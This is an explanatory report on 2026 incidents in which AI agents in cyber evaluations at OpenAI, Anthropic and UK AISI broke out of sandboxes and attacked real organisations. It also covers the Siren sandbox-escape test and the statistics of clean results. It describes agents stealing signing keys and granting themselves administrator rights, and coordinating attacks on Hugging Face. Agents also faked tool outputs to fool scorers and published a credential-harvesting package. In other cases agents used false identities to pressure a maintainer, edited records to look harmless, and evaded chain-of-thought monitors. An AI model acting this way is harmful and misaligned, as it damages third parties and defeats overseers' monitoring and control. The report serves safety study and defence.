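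OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active on the company's own network. On 13 July they had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign credentials, and anyone with that key can make valid administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found the stolen key in storage that required no login and made themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had. Revoking the earlier agents' credentials would not have prevented this, because the new agents could use the key to make new ones.

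At 12:03 that day, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the most serious access to OpenAI's own systems happened in the five and a half hours between. At 14:43, agents used cloud credentials to read 956 entries in a store of secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Just before 16:00, they had root access on a machine underlying Artifactory, and they later gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or products.

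Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

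### Controls that failed and controls that held

Most of OpenAI's controls depended on one package service, Artifactory, and almost every failure inside OpenAI came through it. The block on direct internet connections worked as designed, but agents got around it by sending requests through Artifactory. The separation between agents was ineffective once they could all write to the same place. Artifactory also held administrator credentials worth stealing and ran on a machine that gave agents a route to a cluster.

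Monitoring failed because OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations. Its monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting, and looks for signs of trouble. The software already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, the result is retrospective and comes from monitors that OpenAI had improved using knowledge of the incident. An alert is also useful only if the people who receive it stop the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

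Several narrower limits held. After the July repair, agents obtained low-level Artifactory tokens and tried to turn them into administrator credentials, as they had in June, but failed. They regained administrator access on 13 July only through a new flaw. At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a production node's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that node and a program on it, but the system denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's secrets. Modal's separation between customers also held, so controlling one customer's application did not give agents control of another's. An agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, which set off an automatic test but never became part of the product.

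These successes limited individual agents more than the group as a whole. While one agent had only a node's narrow credentials, others had found broader ones and were sharing what they obtained.

Starting on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. Any test environment that loaded it would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran that code, but it seems mainly to have been lucky in this case.

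### How the agents behaved

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board. Together, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

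The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. The agents made mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages are more reliable than their classifications of motive.

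Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was to learn about the scorer, although OpenAI had at first said that they were after the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

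Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but lacked a reliable sense of who could authorise it. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent, which had no right to those systems either, posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and continued.

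A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the activity. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's workers, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that identified the activity as malicious and took no part, and another that refused to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

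Such restraint was rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it. No agent is known to have told a human. Investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some of those saw no way to do so. An agent that refused to take part therefore reduced the number of attackers by one but left the shared credentials and the message board in place.

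The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, mainly to deceive the automatic scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls, in which the output shown was not what the command had produced. All the examples they found were small tests, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Which record monitors use matters to anyone who plans to catch escalation by reading logs, because these agents had gained enough control of their environment to alter some of the logs.

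### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and moved the affected models to restricted storage. It is also redesigning its research network so that one compromised service no longer opens a path to the internet. In a test devised after the incident, OpenAI's production instructions and harness sharply reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure. Hugging Face closed the two flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

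The changes to monitoring respond most directly to the missed signals. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who must be told of a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

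If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would have had to stop the run, because their investigation had shown that the alert was real. The rule would also have shortened the five and a half hours on 19 July if someone had treated the alert as severe. It still depends on a person answering the page, and OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

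## Other recorded cases in tests and in ordinary use

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check whether its own agents had ever escaped their tests. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four days later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own.

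Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents in these cases did not need to exploit an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, because a route was already open. But nobody had given them authority over the systems they found there.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data (the "flag"). Irregular, which builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. It told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

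In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the same partner's environments. The table shows what the agents took in each case.

| Model | Access it took | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | An account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, then a security company's credentials and live database | Publishing a package may have been the intended solution, but the security company had nothing to do with the exercise |
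| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data | No. The company's name nearly matched that of the fictional target |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | No. The assigned target had shut down |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to an outside organisation's machine, and further credentials | No. The model had accidentally cut off its own target |

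Mythos 5 read a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a package under that name, with code that would collect credentials from any system that installed it. It spent most of the session getting a PyPI account. The model needed an email address and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for money to pay for a number and tried to use credentials for online payment services. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

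PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's database.

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target without success before it came across the real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted a user account. In its written reasoning, it described both the website and the users as real.

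The environment automatically switched off the research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was a sealed replica. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

The Opus 4.6 version accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It identified the task as impossible and ran a command to end it, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It eventually got into an outside organisation's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to become administrator. It also changed the machine's settings to make access easier and read one person's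 private information.

Nobody noticed these incidents while they were happening. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had detected nothing. The search missed a group of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, which is reviewing the incidents independently, so the earliest incident, from January, was the last one it found.

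Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Network isolation was the control that failed. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and neither was watching the logs in real time. Anthropic later ran some of its existing monitoring software on the transcripts to see whether it would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the research model,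 however, the monitor relied on the reasoning and would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was doing. Monitoring chains of thought, which OpenAI now requires, could fail as it did with Mythos 5 if a model wrongly reasons that its actions are harmless.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks to compare the networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, all on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figures for Mythos 5.

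UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and so that it could measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well would need such instructions.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had sent.

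The agent combined two of the routes to extra authority described earlier by creating accounts for itself and using them to ask a person for access while misdescribing what the access was for. It did not get approval, because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

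One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. As with the message board in OpenAI's incident, access one agent had obtained passed to others in supposedly separate runs.

The task did not require any action against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged them to look for one that was not permitted. Other agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

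UK AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It might have gone on for longer if the agent had not used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute could resume most testing, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of tests.

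### How much a false briefing excuses

Anthropic changed its mind about how far the false briefing excused its models. In July it judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were part of a simulation.

This view has considerable merit. Test networks often contain realistic details, so a realistic website does not prove that a model has left the exercise. The models had instructions to attack something but no list of systems to avoid. Anthropic also thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained what was in scope.

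By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run, the model noted that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

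Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified what it was seeing as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

Anthropic also changed what the model had seen and restarted it from chosen points in the transcript. In replays that began just before the model committed to the plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package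 by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of those replays.

A clear reminder of the permitted scope helped Mythos 5 stop, but the effect faded quickly. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Rules stated once at the start of a thousand-action task will therefore probably have little effect.

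The missing instructions are a better excuse for Opus 4.7. The model had already identified its target as real, and more evidence of this made no difference. But when Anthropic added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. A firmer note from the operator stopped the access completely. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed it had permission, and it almost never checked.

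In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, because the model was the most recent of the three then under review. When restarted from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, which suggests that its original decision was lucky.

UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so a false claim that they were offline cannot explain what they did in its incident. Mythos 5 still described the project's maintainer as a "persona" that was part of the exercise.

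Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied how the model reached that conclusion. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to stay within the model's input limit. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading descriptions of people as simulated, and inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nothing reached the internet.

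After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested for alignment.

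The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was based on a project file containing instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target, although many human programmers keep such files because they use Claude to write code. Every invalid argument favoured continuing the attack, which is hard to explain as ordinary confusion.

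Replays may exaggerate how readily a model would begin doing damage, because they start from a transcript in which it has already done much of the damage. The replayed environments are also simulated, so model output that describes them as simulated is correct. A warning in an agent's own summary may influence the model less than the same warning from an operator.

On balance, the briefing explains why Anthropic's models began treating outside systems as targets, and better instructions would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident. The briefing excuses much less of what Mythos 5 did after it saw strong evidence that those systems were real. For prevention, though, a model's access matters more than its beliefs. Neither definition of privilege escalation in the opening section mentions belief, and neither Anthropic nor UK AISI had any right to authorise an attack on outsiders. Anthropic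 thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Escalation in ordinary work

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The company's experience with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggests some caution about that view. The model's system card, published in April 2026, describes early versions that looked for credentials and tried to raise their own permissions while working inside Anthropic. In some cases, the model used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

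Users had given these agents ordinary tasks, and nobody had told them to attack anything. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the agents were trying to finish those tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals. The unauthorized access may therefore have been useful for the work.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let agents based on the model work more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the worst behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. A day is too short to reproduce the long tasks with network access that most worried Anthropic.

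Anthropic says it has not seen equally severe misbehaviour from the final version, but that this version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. In a test of destructive actions on production systems, the final version failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. An agent can collect credentials without destroying anything, so the test is weak evidence of whether the model still looks for them. In its risk report, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but warns that the model's skill in software engineering and security makes it better at working around restrictions.

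Two other cases from 2026 also arose outside security exercises. In April, a coding agent deleted production data using a token it had found. This is the found-credential route, and it led to the deletion only because the token's permissions extended to production. In October, an OpenAI research agent spent from a test wallet without permission. If the agent could already use the wallet, it misused existing authority, and a spending limit would have been the natural remedy. If it first had to obtain the wallet's key, it also acquired new authority.

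### Blocked tasks and late discovery

Most of the agents in the tests were stuck when they tried to get more access. Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, the research model's target had disappeared, and the Opus 4.6 version had cut off its own. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, although some of its agents broke them on tasks they could have solved within the rules.

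Giving agents a working way to give up would therefore be a simple precaution. Anthropic tested this by replaying the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The instruction was less effective once the model had raised doubts about whether the internet was real. It then gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. The Opus 4.6 version had a command for giving up, but it did not work.

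The agents rarely needed much skill to gain access. In the first three incidents, Claude relied on weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities. Much of the extra authority came from exposed credentials. Better isolation at the testing companies would have kept the agents away from those credentials, but other intruders could still have found them.

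The incidents were discovered late and mostly by indirect means. UK AISI noticed unusual traffic, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. The only targeted outsider known to have stopped an attack was the maintainer who had to decide whether to accept a change. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the attacks on them.

### How often agents do this

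Nobody can work out a general rate from these cases. In Anthropic's first search, six runs out of 141,006 led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in about one run in five. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because Anthropic's total covers many models and many tests that gave an agent no reason to look beyond its target, whereas UK AISI ran one difficult exercise and deliberately left the internet open. UK AISI also counted failed attempts.

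The search of 481 million transcripts is reassuring only about the kind of incident it was designed to find. Its first stage looked for public network addresses and web addresses. An agent that took an administrator's key and used it entirely inside a closed network would leave neither, so the search could have missed it.

Disclosure is also selective. The detailed accounts come from organisations that keep complete transcripts, have staff to read them and chose to publish. A company that uses a coding agent may lack the transcripts and the staff, and has little to gain from announcing that its agent used the wrong key. Disclosures also tend to prompt others. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation came forward on the same day as UK AISI, and Järviniemi and colleagues list further incidents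 involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, nearly all of them published in August and September. The cluster is partly a result of when people started looking for misbehaviour, and not only of when it began.

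## Measuring whether agents take access they were not given

The recorded incidents cannot be used to calculate a general rate, so testers have to create the same kind of opportunity many times and count how often a model takes it. Anthropic does this with Siren, a test it published on 24 November 2026. Recent Claude models reached outside their sandboxes in a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found.

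### Ability tests and propensity evaluations

Testers can find out whether an agent can gain access by telling it to try. SandboxEscapeBench, which UK AISI released in March 2026, works this way. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes it as the first benchmark to systematically measure whether agents can break out. The agent starts inside a container, a common kind of lightweight sandbox, and plays a determined attacker who can already run commands there. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the container sits inside a second sandbox with no known vulnerabilities, and the flag the agent must retrieve is in this outer sandbox. An agent that retrieves the flag must therefore have escaped the container, and the outer sandbox should stop it from going further.

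If an agent escapes its container during a test, that proves the container, as configured, was too weak for that model. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the container is secure, because the agent may have had too little time or a poor harness. UK AISI also warns about sandbagging, in which a model that recognises a test deliberately underperforms to look less capable.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task and leaves some extra access available, but never tells the agent to take it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities.

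The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model. An agent might be able to break out of every container yet never do so during ordinary work. That is reassuring if the main worry is that the agent will break out on its own initiative. It is much less reassuring if an outsider can steer the agent by prompt injection, because then only the limits of the agent's ability contain the damage. Low ability protects against both risks, but the next model may be more capable.

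The July incidents happened during ability tests, and OpenAI's models ran without the system prompts or automatic review that its products use. The agents' attacks on outsiders are some evidence of propensity, since no task called for them, but the test conditions made such behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

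Ability tests still help with prevention. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model attack its own sandbox before an evaluation begins, under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. The evaluators can then fix any gap before thousands of agents can find it.

### How Siren works

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which an agent gets a routine task in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The agent might have to repair a service that needs a password, with the password in a file just past a boundary that somebody forgot to close.

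*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, a news summary by Faisal (2026), reports that the test uses 26 weakened environments. They include containers, virtual machines and Linux namespaces, which give a program a restricted view of the computer it runs on. The bait is a credential, a file or a service that looks like the internet. Anthropic also adds "tempters" to the task, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The instructions do not give the agent permission to leave the sandbox.

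Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, and every model faced the same ones. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 without the safeguards it builds into its products. To avoid a repeat of the summer's accidents, it ran all the weakened sandboxes inside a second sandbox with no connection to the outside world.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), explains that Siren separates three things an agent may do: reach or try to reach outside the sandbox, use what it finds there, and use it without any reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the third misaligned use, which Faisal describes as using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

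These distinctions are useful because an agent can cross a boundary while exploring, notice that it has done so, and stop. Counting failed attempts as well as successes also keeps a clumsy model from looking well behaved. But a model that never notices the gap would still get a good score. O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect models to get better at finding ways out as they become more capable, so a low rate in a weak model is little evidence of how a stronger successor will behave.

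Reaching outside can be a security problem even without misaligned use. Some of it would count as privilege escalation under Ji and colleagues' task-based definition. Reading a secret can also do harm by itself, because the secret then sits in the agent's context and logs, where another agent or an intruder may find it. The amount of misaligned use also depends on which interpretations of a task the judge considers reasonable, and a stricter judge would count more of it.

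### Results, and why the system card's figures look so different

The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They made misaligned use of outside material in 0.6% to 1.6% of all scenarios, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios per model. This means that between 2% and 8% of the scenarios in which one of these models reached outside ended in misaligned use. Mythos 5.1 made misaligned use of outside material in 12.7% of all scenarios, and Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

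Earlier in November, Anthropic had published much lower rates in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that reports its tests of the model: 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The roughly tenfold gap between the two results for Mythos 5.2, published two weeks apart, reflects different measurements rather than a change in the model. As Faisal explains, the lower figures come from a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios and count how often a model used outside material, whereas Siren's headline figure counts how often it reached for any.

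| What the figure counts | Test | Recent models | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Siren | 21–32% | At least 25.8% |
| Using material from outside | System card | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 5.1% (Sonnet 5.5) | 39% |
| Using it in a way the task could not justify | Siren | 0.6–1.6% | 25.8% |

The "at least" in the table follows from the definitions, because a model has to reach outside before it can misuse what is there. For both groups of models, the system card's rate of use is higher than Siren's rate of misaligned use, as expected if some use is defensible. But the two tests use different scenarios, so the difference between the rates does not measure the share of defensible use.

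The newest models are at least 16 times better than Mythos 5 on misaligned use. Anthropic has not fully established why. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), O'Rahilly told WIRED that the company had added examples to its supervised training and to a few reinforcement learning environments, and that this "could be a driving factor". O'Rahilly also said that models reason about whether to give in to temptation, which might help the more capable ones.

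Other tests give some reason to think Siren measures a real tendency. Siren ranks Mythos 5 as the worst of the six models, and Mythos 5 was also the model that published the malicious package in Anthropic's tests and took most of the out-of-scope actions in UK AISI's. This agreement covers only one model, though, and Anthropic built its tests knowing what Mythos 5 had done.

A test that every model passes might be a poor one, so it helps to include a model known to behave badly. By August, Anthropic had deliberately trained such a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations where another language model made up the results of every tool call, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested the same way behaved as badly, so the simulations did at least separate a bad model from better ones.

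Models also use gaps left by accident. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had taken advantage of several misconfigured sandboxes, although none of this compromised an outside system.

### What raised the rates

Pressure from deadlines and warnings about cost had little effect on how often models reached outside what they were given. Removing it changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Some scenarios also gave the model broad authority over its machine, and some told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked. Removing such text had a far larger effect. When Anthropic did so, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

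An agent told that it has full authority over a machine and should look everywhere has some grounds for thinking that the next directory is included. Part of what Siren records as reaching outside may therefore be a disagreement about how far a vague grant extends. The same difficulty makes it hard to specify the minimal set of actions for a task.

Broad phrases in an agent's instructions are convenient because they stop the agent from asking about every step, but they seem to be riskier than telling it to hurry.

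### What lowered them

Anthropic tried three mitigations, none of which involved repairing the sandbox or retraining the model.

| Mitigation | Effect in Siren |
|---|---|
| Instructions that name the type of sandbox and give six rules about its boundary | Every model became 68–96% less likely to reach outside |
| A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
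| Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run | In replays, it blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted material in 96–100% of misaligned-use cases |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

The first two rows use different units. A 96% reduction is relative to a model's starting rate, so it would take a model from 32% to about 1.3%. A reduction of 33 points is subtracted directly from the starting rate. According to 杨, the written rules alone brought the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 to about 2% or lower.

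One of the six rules tells the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". This gives a stuck agent an acceptable option, as the reporting tool does for an agent that has found a security hole. Without the tool, the agent can only use the hole or leave it without usefully reporting it. The result is consistent with the replays of Anthropic's own incidents, in which a model that could end an impossible task without penalty usually did.

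Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a claim such as "you have no internet access" may turn out to be false. A model that discovers it does have access still hasn't been told whether it may use it, and may start to treat everything it sees as possibly fake.

The written rules may work less well outside Siren, because the effect of reminding the agent of its permitted scope faded quickly in the replays of Mythos 5's incident. This is less of a problem for agents doing routine tasks in Siren than for agents that take a thousand actions in a row.

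The figures for auto mode come from *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) and are based on replays of recorded runs. A replay shows whether the check would have stopped a particular command, but not what the agent would have tried next. Several agents in the recorded incidents looked for another route when one was blocked.

Siren shows that clear rules are an easy-to-add second layer of protection for when a sandbox has a flaw nobody knows about. It does not support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any sandbox. Anthropic had broken the sandbox in every scenario, so the test could not compare rules with working isolation. Anthropic says that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

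### OpenAI's comparison and a test of cheating

OpenAI found in a test that its production instructions and harness sharply reduced attacks on infrastructure. That test was also a propensity evaluation, and it bears on whether the instructions and harness would have changed the agents' behavior in July, when the agents had neither.

The comparison changes the instructions and the harness together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the difference. This matters because a model can reason its way around an instruction, as Mythos 5 did, while a harness that withholds a tool doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

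A relative improvement is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. Mythos 5 went outside its scope in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs. If that became a hundred times rarer, it would still do so in about one run in 500. That rate would be excellent for a laboratory that runs a few dozen supervised tests, but poor for a company that starts thousands of agents every day.

Cheating benchmarks overlap with tests of access, because an agent sometimes cheats by opening a file it should not have opened. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished cheating benchmark run by the research group Goodhart Labs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs on average, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

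In arriving at the lower figure, peralice found that Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions did not match the code. The descriptions sounded fine, so on a first reading of the transcripts the automatic graders seemed to have wrongly flagged an honest model. Anyone who measures unauthorised access by reading what an agent says it did could make the same mistake. It is safer to count files opened, credentials used and connections made, using records that the agent cannot edit.

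### What a clean result can rule out

With all three mitigations, five models had no misaligned use in more than 1,700 scenarios. Their true rate may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to appear in a test of that size.

Suppose an agent takes forbidden access with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no event in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which gives

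p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate at which an agent takes access it was not given were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events in a million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,700 | About 1 in 570 | About 1,800 |
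| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

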